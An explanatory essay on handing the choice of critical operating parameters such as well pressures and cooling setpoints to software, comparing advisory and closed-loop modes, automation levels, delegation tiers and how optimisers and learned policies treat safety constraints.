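# Algorithms that set critical operating parameters: delegating the decision, assuring it and answering for it

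## What is handed over when software sets the values

An operating parameter is a value, such as a pressure, dose or speed, that determines how a physical process or treatment runs. For most of industrial history people chose these values themselves, often with a computer's advice from the mid-twentieth century onwards. In drilling, chemical processing, building cooling, aviation and medicine, software now sometimes chooses the value and sends it straight to the equipment. A wrong value in these fields can injure people or wreck a plant, so an organisation that hands this choice to software needs to know what it is giving up.

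In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for the cooling plant in Google's data centres, and operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the successor, which controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks, mathematical models fitted to past data, predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The program selects the combination predicted to use the least energy while satisfying a set of safety constraints. The control system at the site checks the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

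The idea came from the operators. They had learned from the recommendations, for instance to spread the cooling load over more machines, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. For safety, Google held the program to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings. Even so, the company reported that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling, compared with the plant's earlier performance, grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later.

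The cooling machines stayed the same, but decision authority, the power to set a parameter without anyone else's approval, moved from people to the software. The 2016 program worked in advisory mode, in which the software proposes a value and a person decides whether to enter it. Its successor works in closed-loop mode, in which the software's value goes to the equipment without a person approving it. Google's operators can still leave AI control at any moment, and the site's ordinary rules then take over. That power is worth having, but it doesn't let operators approve each value before it takes effect. Scales of automation with many more steps exist, and they matter when an organisation chooses which decisions to hand over.

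Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly. The US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) uses the term for any arrangement in which a process's output feeds back to keep the process on target, whoever chose the target. A home heating system is a closed loop in that sense. As a way of delegating a decision, closed-loop mode means only that no person approves the decision.

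### The layers of a control system

In industrial plants, a local controller usually sits between a decision-making program and a valve. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature. The controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the value the property must reach and hold, and calculates a correction. An actuator, typically a valve or a motor, then makes the correction. According to NIST, such loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

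A supervisory system collects data from the local controllers and sends them setpoints. Operators watch the process on screens, where they can also change setpoints and adjust the controllers. A protection layer, which is equipment or a procedure separate from the controller, stops a hazardous sequence when the controller fails. In chemical plants and refineries, this layer is commonly a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically apart from the control system so that one fault could not disable both. Some newer designs let the two exchange information, so anyone relying on the protection layer needs to know which kind the plant has.

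Software that chooses setpoints usually belongs in the supervisory layer. The handover can therefore be almost invisible on the plant floor, because the valve, the local controller and the operator's screen may all stay the same when the source of the setpoint changes.

It is hard to tell from company publications how far industry has gone. In November 2026, Evonik, a German chemicals company, described AI that helps with questions such as which temperatures are best and how to run a column, the tower in which a plant separates liquids. That description fits either mode. Three safety specialists at the Norwegian oil company Equinor, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), write in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that the energy sector increasingly uses AI in operations with considerable potential for major accidents.

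Official advice and commercial ambition differ on how much control AI should have. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine government agencies from seven countries advise owners of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays in response. Six months later, Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announced the product, with the petrochemical company Borouge International as the customer. The vendor's announcement is clear evidence of what the industry wants to sell.

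### Why a thermostat is a different case

Thermostats have controlled heating automatically for generations, and governors have controlled engine speed for even longer. But a thermostat tracks a value that a person chose. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and it switches the heating on and off to keep the room near that temperature. Its designer can also list every situation it will meet, because the room can only be too cold, too warm or close enough. The software discussed here chooses the target value itself, and it does so from combinations of readings that nobody listed in advance.

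Computers have been choosing setpoints since the 1950s. Pitt's *Taking a Look Back at Control* describes how an RW-300 computer went online in March 1959 at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Every hour it adjusted 19 parameters of a unit that turned propylene into gasoline, and conversion rose from 80 to 91 percent. The first process computers changed the setpoints of conventional controllers, so the plant kept running when the computer was off. *We’ve Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), a paper-industry memoir from the Computer History Museum, describes control-room knobs turning by themselves as an IBM machine altered the setpoints.

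The case for letting the computer act was also much the same as Google's. In *How To Plan Computer Control*, Phister (1959) considered having the computer only print "operating guides" for the operators. He argued that raw materials, weather and equipment could change several times a day, sometimes every minute, and that a printed table covering all the cases would be too cumbersome to use. Phister had a commercial interest in this conclusion, as director of engineering at the company that sold the RW-300, but operators at Google complained of similar effort almost sixty years later.

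People now write down less of how software chooses a setpoint. Phister's engineers began with an equation for operating profit. They added constraints, such as keeping a certain reactor below 500 pounds per square inch, and then equations that linked the product to everything affecting it. The computer solved these for the setpoints, and an engineer who wondered why a setpoint had moved could work through the same equations. The engineers had already fitted some of their equations to plant records by regression, but a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions that is fitted to data or simulation instead of written by hand, goes much further. It may contain no line that an engineer can read as the reason for a particular value. Several other kinds of software can also choose setpoints, and they differ a good deal in how far a person can check them.

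In *Safety in the Digital Age* (2023), the safety researchers Le Coze and Antonsen ask what happens to power and decision-making authority in hazardous industries when organisations delegate to machines "a new chunk of what used to be human decision making". In the closing chapter, they argue that digital technology no longer fits the usual idea of a tool as something that extends what its user does. The newer systems perform tasks, distribute work, interpret the present situation, predict the next one and make decisions, which shapes what the people around them see and do.

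The editors base this conceptual argument on case studies from several industries. Talk of a technology's "agency" can suggest more than it establishes, but the argument does not require software to have intentions. The defensible part is that an outcome can now depend on a choice that nobody at the site made, and that the people who shaped the choice (modellers, programmers, whoever prepared the data) may work for another company and never think of themselves as part of a hazardous operation. That seems right for closed-loop mode. The claim is weaker for advisory mode but still partly holds, because advice also directs people's attention.

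### A constructed example: the pressure in an oil well

The following example applies real physics to an invented well, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Drilling crews face the problem it describes every time they add a length of pipe.

While a crew drills, pumps push a heavy fluid called mud down the drill pipe, and it returns to the surface around the outside of the pipe. The pressure at the bottom of the well has to stay above the pore pressure, which is the pressure of the fluids in the surrounding rock, or those fluids enter the well. It also has to stay below the fracture pressure, or the rock breaks and mud escapes into it. In the constructed example, the pore pressure is 460 bar and the fracture pressure is 480 bar.

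In the technique known as managed pressure drilling, three things add up to the pressure at the bottom, according to SPE's *Mitigate Pore Pressure and Frac Gradient Window Uncertainty Using Intelligent Managed Pressure Drilling Systems* (2019), a presentation from the Society of Petroleum Engineers:

well-bottom pressure = mud column + friction + surface back pressure

The mud column contributes 441.5 bar, about the pressure exerted by 3,000 metres of mud one and a half times as dense as water. Friction in the moving mud adds 12 bar. A choke, an adjustable valve that restricts the mud's flow out at the surface, adds 15 bar of back pressure while the pumps are running. The total is 468.5 bar, safely between the limits.

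When the crew then stops the pumps to add pipe, the mud stops moving and the friction disappears. PetroWiki's *Managed pressure drilling* describes how to compensate by raising the choke pressure as the pumps stop and lowering it as they return to speed. To restore 468.5 bar, the choke must now supply 27 bar.

| Pumps | Back pressure | Well-bottom pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 15 bar | 468.5 bar | Within limits |
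| Off | 15 bar | 456.5 bar | Fluid enters the well |
| Off | 27 bar | 468.5 bar | Within limits |
| On | 27 bar | 480.5 bar | The rock breaks |

The same 27 bar is correct in one state and harmful in the other, and the harm depends on the size of the error. *Boundary Control and Estimation for Under-Balanced Drilling with Uncertain Reservoir Parameters* (2021), a paper on a related technique, models gas inflow as proportional to the shortfall below pore pressure, and as zero when there is no shortfall.

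A constant 22.5 bar would stay within the limits, giving 476 bar with the pumps on and 464 bar with them off, but it would leave only 4 bar to spare at the nearer limit each time. Adjusting the choke keeps at least 8.5 bar to spare, and the larger margin is useful because the crew has only estimates of the pore and fracture pressures. However, it requires somebody, or something, to choose a new value whenever the pumps stop, restart or change speed.

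In this well, the sensors are gauges and flow meters, and a local controller moves the choke to hold the back-pressure setpoint. The driller is the operator, and the protection layer includes the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves that can seal the well. In the 2021 paper, "the driller or a control law" determines the choke pressure. Pavlov and Kaasa (2011), in *Statoil: Automatic MPD a coming reality*, divide an automated system of this kind into a hydraulic model of the well and a choke controller. The choke controller resembles the thermostat, while the program that uses the model to turn 15 bar into 27 chooses the setpoint.

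How much the software decides depends on which values people still set. If the driller fixes a target of 468.5 bar at the bottom of the well, the program sets only the back pressure. If the program also sets the target, using its own estimates of where the rock will leak or break, it determines the safety margin as well. Both arrangements could be sold under the same label. A buyer can tell them apart by working up through the setpoints and checking who or what sets each one.

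### What changes once nobody approves the value

Suppose a faulty flow meter reads zero while the pumps are running. In advisory mode, the program proposes 27 bar, and a driller who can hear the pumps has a chance to reject it. In closed-loop mode, the program tightens the choke without review, the pressure at the bottom climbs to 480.5 bar, and the crew may not notice the mistake until mud is being lost into the rock. Frequent adjustments also create more chances for error. A five-minute cycle like Google's produces up to 288 rounds of instructions a day.

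The driller's work changes from deciding to monitoring. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, the country's offshore drilling regulator, cites research by the institute Sintef which found that the load on people monitoring such systems can already be high and should not grow. Phister raised a related difficulty in 1959, writing that operators might have to take over only every couple of months, so the plant would have to keep them in training.

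A designer's assumptions also become operating decisions. The program for the constructed well may use a figure of 12 bar for friction at full flow. If rock cuttings thicken the mud and the true figure reaches 20 bar, the usual 15 bar of back pressure brings the pressure in the well to 476.5 bar, and the margin below the fracture pressure shrinks from 11.5 bar to 3.5. A driller might have noticed the thicker mud and asked for less back pressure, but the modeller who chose 12 bar may never have visited a rig. The Norwegian regulator finds that oil companies often outsource the development of such models to suppliers, who tend to have limited experience of offshore operations.

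Finally, a good record in advisory mode is only limited evidence that a program will be safe in closed-loop mode. If the program for the well has made 1,000 recommendations without an accident, but drillers rejected ten of them, the record reflects the drillers' decisions as well as the program's recommendations. In closed-loop mode, those ten values would have reached the choke. The record also covers only the conditions that people allowed to arise. Gamble and Gao report that Google's program, when in direct control, found ways of cooling that surprised the operators, including using winter weather to make colder water than usual. This saved energy, but it also took the plant into conditions where the operators' experience, and any record built on their choices, was a less useful guide.

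## Choosing which decisions to hand over

The constructed well involves decisions about the target pressure, the back pressure at the choke, the pump rate, and whether to seal the well. A company could sensibly let software make some of these decisions but not others. It therefore needs a precise way to describe each arrangement and criteria for choosing between them.

### Levels and stages of automation

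*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study from research on underwater vehicles, set out the best-known description of how far a computer takes over from a person, a scale with ten levels. In the version now in common use, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2, 3 and 4 the computer offers a full set of options, a short list, or one suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without involving the person at all.

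Levels 2 to 5 are forms of advisory mode, and levels 6 to 10 are closed-loop mode. Level 6 is closed-loop even though the person has a veto, because the value takes effect without their approval. If a driller misses the countdown while dealing with a stuck pipe, the value still reaches the choke.

A single level also hides the fact that most jobs have several parts. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a separate level for each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the constructed well, the gauges gather information, the hydraulic model analyses it, the program decides on 27 bar, and the choke controller acts. If the driller must approve every value, a supplier could fairly call this level 5, even though the analysis behind each value relies on a friction estimate that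 nobody on the rig can check.

The stages of an emergency disconnection on an offshore drilling rig can be automated to very different degrees. Thrusters hold a floating rig above its well, and a long pipe called a riser connects the two. If the rig moves too far, the riser or the well can break. To prevent this, an automatic sequence can cut whatever is inside the blowout preventer, seal the well and release the riser. The sequence takes about 40 seconds in shallow water. Crews usually start it by hand, but some rigs have a trigger that starts it automatically when the rig's recorded position crosses a fixed limit.

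Norwegian researchers examined how far to automate this decision. They studied the procedures, interviewed four people with close to 40 years of combined offshore experience, and then rated each stage on the ten-level scale.

| Stage | Crew starts the sequence | Automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 7 for instrument readings, 1 for sights and sounds | The same |
| Analysing the next few seconds | 4 | 7 |
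| Analysing the next few hours | 1 | 1 |
| Deciding | 4 | 10 |
| Acting | 10 | 10 |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and an average of them would be useless to a rig owner. "Fully automatic" is accurate for the last two stages of a rig with the automatic trigger. To describe the whole rig that way would badly mislead anyone planning the crew's work, because somebody still has to listen for a failing thruster and judge how the weather will change by evening.

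Levels and stages are better for recording who does what than for predicting how well it will go. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a fellow researcher that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems and that their predictions often fail in practice. Similar caution applies to newer software, for which *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) separates authority, meaning which decisions a program may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. If a tired driller approves a program's suggestions within half a second, the program has a great deal of autonomy despite having little formal authority. In the paper's simulation of a beer supply chain, more autonomy helped the companies upstream and hurt those downstream, which is another reason to be wary of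 using a single level of autonomy for a whole operation.

### Criteria that conflict

Whether to delegate a decision depends most on five things: how severe the harm from a wrong value could be, whether anyone can undo the effect, how much time there is, whether a person or a machine would recognise the value as wrong, and how good the sensors are.

Whether a command is reversible depends more on its effect than on the command itself. A choke that has closed too far can reopen within seconds, but reopening it does not repair broken rock. Recognising a wrong value usually takes a second source of information. For example, whether 27 bar is safe depends on the pumps, and a faulty flow meter can mislead both the program and the person checking it.

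The criteria often conflict. Severe and irreversible consequences are reasons to keep a person in charge, while a shortage of time is a reason to let software act. Emergency disconnection involves both. Acting too late can damage the well, but disconnecting unnecessarily leaves cut pipe in it that is slow, expensive and sometimes risky to recover. Many past disconnections were unnecessary. One planning scenario for a thruster failure gives the operator ten seconds to notice the problem and five to diagnose it.

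The automatic trigger is defensible because the decision depends almost entirely on one measurement. The researchers found 45 pieces of information that could bear on the decision, 30 of which affect events within seconds, but operators under pressure use only a handful. If the rig has crossed the outer limit, the procedures call for disconnection. The researchers concluded that rigs with the automatic trigger already have a suitable level of automation for this fast decision, and that other rigs would be safer with one.

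The researchers made this conditional on better position data. One interviewee described an incident in which a large wave pushed a rig past its limit so quickly that the positioning system did not register it. The operator checked the raw satellite readings and disconnected. An automatic trigger would have been late because it relies on the delayed position. A weakness of human operators is that they sometimes let a rig stray over the limit because they expect the next wave to bring it back, and the researchers saw no case for programming software to do the same.

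The researchers saw the most room for new automation in a slower decision, whether to make a planned disconnection hours before trouble arrives. Operators find this harder than the emergency itself and decide largely by feel. Software could analyse the weather, the currents and the state of the rig, then present likely scenarios for a person to choose between. With only four interviewees, the study is weak evidence about rigs in general, but the researchers' reasoning is still useful. They would fully automate the urgent decision, which has a simple test, and have software advise on the slow one, which requires judgement.

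In medicine, by contrast, Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, count time-critical consequences as a reason to keep a task with the physician. The two positions are compatible. On the rig, a measurement identifies the emergency and the response is the same each time, whereas when a patient is deteriorating for unclear reasons, there is no decisive measurement or standard response. Urgency favours delegation only when a reliable signal identifies the situation and the prearranged response is tolerable even if it proves unnecessary.

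### When software has the authority and a person keeps the responsibility

Delegating a decision to a computer does not automatically delegate responsibility for the result. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), considered users who remain responsible for the outcome and can in principle overrule the computer, but in practice can only accept or reject its solution. He saw a danger that some would always find grounds for calling the machine unreliable, while others would never overrule it because the consequences of being wrong after an override were too serious. Woods called this the "responsibility/authority double-bind". He pointed out that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over the authority and the responsibility together.

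This problem arises in advisory mode, where the person formally holds the authority, so an approval step does not guarantee that anyone is really deciding. If a drilling company investigates every rejected recommendation where the rejection caused a delay, but never reviews the accepted ones, its drillers will soon learn to accept. As a remedy, Woods proposed designing the computer to help the user reach a decision by supplying evidence instead of a finished answer. For the well, that might mean showing the pump speed and the predicted pressure next to the proposed 27 bar.

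In closed-loop mode, the person who remains responsible has extra work to do. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) defines a mismatch as a case in which one party has the authority to carry out a task and another is responsible for its outcome. The responsible party then has to obtain information, monitor the other party and perhaps intervene. A plan that lists only who performs each task leaves out this work.

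Their simulation followed three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. It tested 25 arrangements, combining five ways of dividing authority between the aircraft and air traffic control with five ways of dividing responsibility. Each party's total load, counting both tasks and monitoring, depended more on who held responsibility than on who held authority. That result follows partly from the set-up, since the simulation added a monitoring task whenever it detected a mismatch, and its pilots and controllers acted instantly and never made mistakes. The timing of the load is more informative, and an average would not have shown it. In one run the controller had three bursts of heavy monitoring, one of which began just as a two-minute peak in workload was ending.

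Feigh and Pritchett (2014) argue in *Requirements for effective function allocation* that dividing up work creates coordination work, and that every person or machine must be able to handle all its duties, including coordination. The choke program makes its largest adjustments during the driller's busiest minutes of a pipe connection. If the driller cannot manage the connection and supervise the program at the same time, the company should assign the monitoring to someone who can do it, or keep the program in advisory mode and slow the operation down.

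### Sorting decisions into tiers

Several proposals from 2026 turn such criteria into tiers that an organisation fills in before it installs anything. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, address agentic AI, which includes language-model agents: programs in which a large language model chooses steps and carries them out through other software. They start by asking whether the job needs an agent at all. A good candidate meets most of six criteria:

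- Nobody can list the steps in advance.
- The work depends on unstructured material such as notes and letters.
- It requires action across several systems.
- Someone can check progress before harm occurs.
- Safeguards such as approval or reversible actions can contain the risk.
- The team can state beforehand how much better than the existing method the agent must be.

In one example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges must cut delays and medication errors by at least 20 percent over 90 patient episodes. Some conditions rule an agent out however many criteria it meets. They include an existing fixed procedure that works well enough, outcomes that nobody can verify, and actions that are irreversible or high-stakes.

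A delegation policy then places each action in one of three tiers. The discharge agent may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists by itself. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may never sign a discharge order or change a standing prescription. The policy also states when the agent must stop, for instance if chart data is still missing after two hours.

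Discharging a patient is plainly high-stakes, so a strict reading of the scheme's disqualifying conditions would exclude the agent altogether. The scheme still permits the agent because the policy divides the job into separate actions and prohibits the dangerous ones. The scheme therefore depends on how well the policy divides the job. Arora and colleagues developed the scheme with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on working systems.

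The clinical scheme from Pan and colleagues goes further in letting the tiers change. They call it an "automation scope of practice", after the rules on what each kind of health worker may do. A hospital assigns each task to one of four tiers according to clinical risk, how easily someone can verify the output, time pressure and the need for a physician's judgement.

| Tier | Role of the AI | Example |
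|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provides information or options only | Setting a chemotherapy dose |
| 1 | Assists with low-risk work that is easy to check | Drafting a clinical note |
| 2 | Analyses under supervision | Flagging a dose that may be too high for weak kidneys |
| 3 | Acts within fixed rules, with later audits | Scheduling routine follow-up |

Drug dosing appears in both tier 0 and tier 2, because warning about a dose and choosing one are different decisions. A task moves to a more restrictive tier when the patient becomes unstable, when data are missing, or when the case falls outside the conditions in which the hospital validated the software. The same rule would suit industrial plants, where a delegation that is reasonable in steady running may be unreasonable during start-up. The scheme is a reasoned proposal without trial results. If its tiers require too many checks, they will produce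 the alert fatigue that Pan and colleagues warn about.

Tiers can also be loosened. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) recommends that kidney clinics start by using AI agents in advisory and coordinating roles and add limited autonomous actions as evidence accumulates, while clinicians keep decisions about diagnosis and treatment. The advisory stage can supply only part of that evidence, because clinicians filter what the software proposes.

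### Does a person need to approve each value?

The guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies issued in December 2025 favors having a person approve AI decisions. It advises limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, according to the guidance, because these models can produce plausible but false information. Where AI does change how equipment runs, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to create points at which a person can step in.

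This advice is voluntary, and "limit" is weaker than "prohibit". The guidance also mentions local controllers that run small pre-trained models to balance loads or maintain a safe state. Its safety argument is strong where the approver can observe the effects of a bad value in time to act, and weaker where approval has become a formality of the kind Woods described. The agencies' other reason, the time AI takes to respond, supports leaving fast control to conventional equipment rather than adding an approver, who would add further delay.

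By contrast, some companies already run AI in closed-loop mode, where it acts without an operator's approval. Google did so to save its operators effort, although a five-minute cycle leaves time for them to approve each instruction. Its experience supports delegation where a poor choice mainly wastes energy and other equipment checks every instruction, but it is weak evidence about a reactor or an oil well.

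Speed is a better argument for closed-loop control, because some processes would be out of limits before anyone could read a recommendation. But speed justifies automation, which need not involve AI. The automatic trigger on a drilling rig, for example, compares a position with a limit, and an engineer can test that rule exhaustively. The agencies concentrate on machine learning, language models and agents because these raise harder safety questions than older automation. Their guidance tells owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job, so an owner can follow it and still automate an urgent response.

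The agencies' position is therefore a sound default for decisions that could injure people, but it is too cautious for software that seeks efficiency within limits that other equipment enforces. Decisions that are dangerous, urgent and too complicated for a fixed rule are the hardest to assign, and it may be better to change the process to allow more time for them.

### The decisions in the constructed well

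For the constructed well, the criteria lead to a different answer for each decision.

| Decision | Mode | Who or what can fix the value |
|---|---|---|
| Target pressure | Advisory | Driller, after reviewing the program's proposal |
| Back pressure, and so choke position | Closed-loop, within set limits | Program, through the choke controller |
| Pump rate | Advisory | Driller |
| Shut-in (sealing the well) | Outside the program's authority | Driller or a separate protection layer |

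The target pressure changes over hours, so there is time for review, and a wrong target is hard to spot. Suppose the fracture pressure is 480 bar, but the program estimates it at 490 and aims for the middle of the safe range it calculates. It would raise the target from 468.5 to 475 bar and cut the real margin from 11.5 bar to 5, while every gauge showed the well on target. The best available check is a geologist or engineer who doubts the estimate, so the program should show them the estimate as well as the target.

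Decisions about back pressure are urgent. If the pumps take 60 seconds to stop and friction pressure falls evenly from 12 bar to zero, the well loses 0.2 bar every second. If the choke doesn't respond, the well pressure falls to the pore pressure after 42.5 seconds. If a driller took 30 seconds to check and approve a new value, the well pressure would be only 2.5 bar above the pore pressure before the choke began to move, and friction pressure would still be falling.

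The crew could slow the pumps to a stop over ten minutes, so that a 30-second delay would lower the pressure by only 0.6 bar. But nine extra minutes at each stop and each restart would add 30 hours over 100 pipe connections. Alternatively, the driller could approve a table in advance that matches each pump speed to a back pressure. The driller would still control the values, but the table would be wrong whenever the mud's friction differed from the assumed figure.

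Closed-loop mode is reasonable for the back pressure on two conditions. The program needs an operating envelope, meaning a range of values and conditions within which it may act. It also needs independent evidence of whether the pumps are running, for example from both the flow meter and the pump's own speed sensor. If the two disagree, the choke can move to hold 22.5 bar, a back pressure within this well's limits whether the pumps are on or off, and the driller can take over. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the decision moves to a more restrictive tier when its data become unreliable.

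Decisions about the pump rate are less urgent and require more knowledge of the surroundings. Starting the pumps while people are still handling an open pipe could injure them, and the program has no sensor that shows where they are. If the program controlled both the pumps and the choke, one faulty reading could also make it push the well pressure off target with both at once. The program can recommend a rate and how gradually to change it, and leave the driller to make the change.

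Shut-in looks most like emergency disconnection, although an ordinary shut-in need not cut the pipe. Delay lets more fluid into the well, and a needless shut-in mainly wastes time, so the driller should be free to order one without waiting for confirmation. An automatic trigger is worth considering if the rig can reliably detect more mud coming out than going in. Mud draining back from the surface pipes can briefly give the same reading, so the trigger would need testing against false alarms. The trigger should have its own sensors and a simple fixed rule, because a fault in the pressure program may be the reason the well needs sealing. The pressure program may recommend a shut-in, but it should not be able to block one or reopen the well afterwards.

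## Choosing the software and stating its objective

The drilling company in the constructed example has decided to let a program set the back pressure, but it still has to choose a kind of program and state the program's aim. The two choices depend on each other. An engineer states the aim as a formula for some kinds of software, as a cost or a reward for others, and as instructions in plain English for the newest kind.

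### Four ways to choose a value

A fixed control law is a rule that an engineer writes in advance. The standard example in industry is the PID controller, which reacts to current, accumulated and changing errors, as Rawat explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026). For the well, the law could be a single line:

back pressure = 27 bar − expected friction at the current pump speed

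This gives 27 bar with the pumps off and 15 bar at full speed, and an engineer can calculate its output for every pump speed in between before drilling starts. The output will be wrong if an assumed value is wrong, for example if thicker mud raises the friction above the assumed 12 bar.

A predictive optimiser contains a model of the process, which it uses to forecast the effects of possible moves. It then picks the series of moves predicted to best meet its objective within stated limits. The common industrial version, model predictive control (MPC), repeats this calculation at every step. Engineers can compare the model's forecasts with plant records and read the objective and the limits line by line.

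Learned policies usually come from reinforcement learning. A program tries actions on a simulator or on real equipment, or learns from records of past actions, and adjusts its rule to favour the actions that earned more reward. Since nobody writes the rule, engineers have to judge it mainly by testing its behaviour. Rawat warns that these algorithms are sensitive to their settings and starting points, and can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign that they have done so.

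A language-model agent receives a written description of the plant's state and generates text that names an action.

| Kind | How it picks a value | What engineers can check beforehand | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed control law | Applies a written rule | The output for every listed input | Conditions the rule left out |
| Predictive optimiser | Searches for the lowest predicted cost within limits | The model, the cost and the limits | A wrong model, or limits that leave no solution |
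| Learned policy | Applies a rule fitted to data or simulation | Behaviour in the cases they test | Unfamiliar conditions, or a reward that omits something important |
| Language-model agent | Generates text from a description of the plant | The instructions and the list of permitted actions | A wrong or invented diagnosis, and answers that vary |

Options further down the table are harder to check, so a buyer should want a reason for each step away from the fixed law. For the well, a slow choke could be such a reason. Suppose the choke can raise the back pressure by only 0.1 bar per second, while friction falls by 0.2 bar per second during the 60 seconds it takes the pumps to stop. A fixed law that follows the pump speed cannot raise the back pressure fast enough, and the well pressure drops 6 bar to 462.5 bar, just 2.5 bar above the pore pressure. An optimiser that has the driller's pump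 schedule can start closing the choke 30 seconds early. The pressure then rises to 471.5 bar, falls to 465.5 bar and recovers, so it is never more than 3 bar off target. If the choke is fast, the optimiser loses this advantage and the fixed law is the better purchase.

### What an optimiser minimises

Google has published the whole problem that one of its optimisers solves. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, controlled the fans and water valves that cool a server floor. Every 30 seconds, their program solved a problem of this form:

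minimise the sum, over the coming steps, of q × (x − target)² + r × (u − u_min)²

subject to:

- x follows the process model
- u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max
- the change in u per step ≤ a fixed maximum

Here x stands for the predicted temperatures and air pressures, and u for the fan speeds and valve openings. The weights q and r set how much a degree of error matters compared with extra fan power or water. The linear process model predicted each reading from the last five time steps of nearby readings and controls, together with outside influences such as the servers' power use. The program carried out only the first move of each plan before solving again with fresh readings, which limits the damage from a poor forecast.

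The team fitted the model to three hours of data, during which the program varied the fans and valves at random within a safe range. They also tried a model fitted to a week of records from the old controllers. It had 56 times as much data but did worse, with an average cost of 117.9 in comparable conditions, against 110.2 for the first model. The old controllers had kept conditions on the floor so steady that their records held little information about the effect of changing a setting. An owner who plans to build a model from years of plant history should expect the same difficulty.

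The formula sets hard limits on the fans and valves but not on temperature. A temperature error only adds to the total being minimised, so the optimiser will allow some error if avoiding it takes enough power and water. That trade-off is sensible on a server floor but would be dangerous in the well, so the company should add a constraint that keeps the predicted pressure between 460 and 480 bar, with a margin at each end.

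The squared error also needs care, because it treats misses above and below the target as equally bad. A pressure 10 bar above the target of 468.5 bar is still within the limits, but at 10 bar below it, fluid enters the well. Both misses add 100 to the objective. An engineer who notices that the squared error is wrong for this well can correct it by penalizing low pressure more heavily than high.

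Even a hard limit in an optimiser applies only to the predicted pressure. If the mud thickens and the friction figure is out of date, the program can keep the predicted pressure exactly on target while the real pressure is well above the target.

### What a learned policy maximises

For a learned policy the usual aim is the expected discounted reward, which Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, write as:

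J = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

At each step t, the process is in state s, the policy takes action a, and the reward R scores the result. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything that might happen, such as different weather or faults.

The discount factor, γ, determines how much slow harm counts when a policy is trained. With γ at 0.99 and a decision every five minutes, a consequence 24 hours away has about 5.5 percent of the weight of an immediate one. Training therefore does little to penalise damage that builds up over days.

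Su and colleagues distinguish instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, from cumulative ones, which limit a sum or an average. A limit on average pressure alone would not protect the well. Suppose a program reverses the choke settings, applying 27 bar with the pumps on and 15 bar with them off. The pressure is then 480.5 bar with the pumps on, which breaks the rock, and 456.5 bar with them off, which lets fluid in. If the pumps are on half the time, the average is still exactly on target at 468.5 bar.

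A limit on how often violations occur is better but can still be misleading. A program that makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 a year, so a permitted violation rate of 0.1 percent allows about 105 violations. If each lasts until the next decision, they add up to almost nine hours, and the constraint allows them all to occur on the same night. That may be acceptable if the constraint protects the comfort of office workers, but one violation may be too many if it limits a pressure that can fracture rock.

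Many training methods do not guarantee even this much. The simplest subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation, which lets the policy trade violations for other gains. If an hour of rig time is worth 100 points and a small inflow of fluid loses 50, the best policy accepts an inflow whenever that saves more than half an hour. Another common method, Lagrangian relaxation, adjusts the penalty during training. Su and colleagues class both as methods that encourage compliance with limits without guaranteeing it. Other methods correct each action before it takes effect, and these can guarantee hard limits in theory. Su and colleagues caution that the guarantee may still fail on real equipment, because simulations differ from the systems they represent.

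A supplier's statement that a policy "satisfies its safety constraints" is incomplete. The buyer also needs to know whether each limit applies at every instant or on average, and whether the training method enforces it or only rewards compliance.

### Google's cooling software and its label

The original announcements about Google's data centres don't use the term "reinforcement learning", although people often cite the data centres as its great industrial success. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) calls the advisory system machine learning. The system used neural networks trained on past sensor readings to predict the ratio of the building's total energy use to its computers' energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could screen out recommendations likely to break an operating limit.

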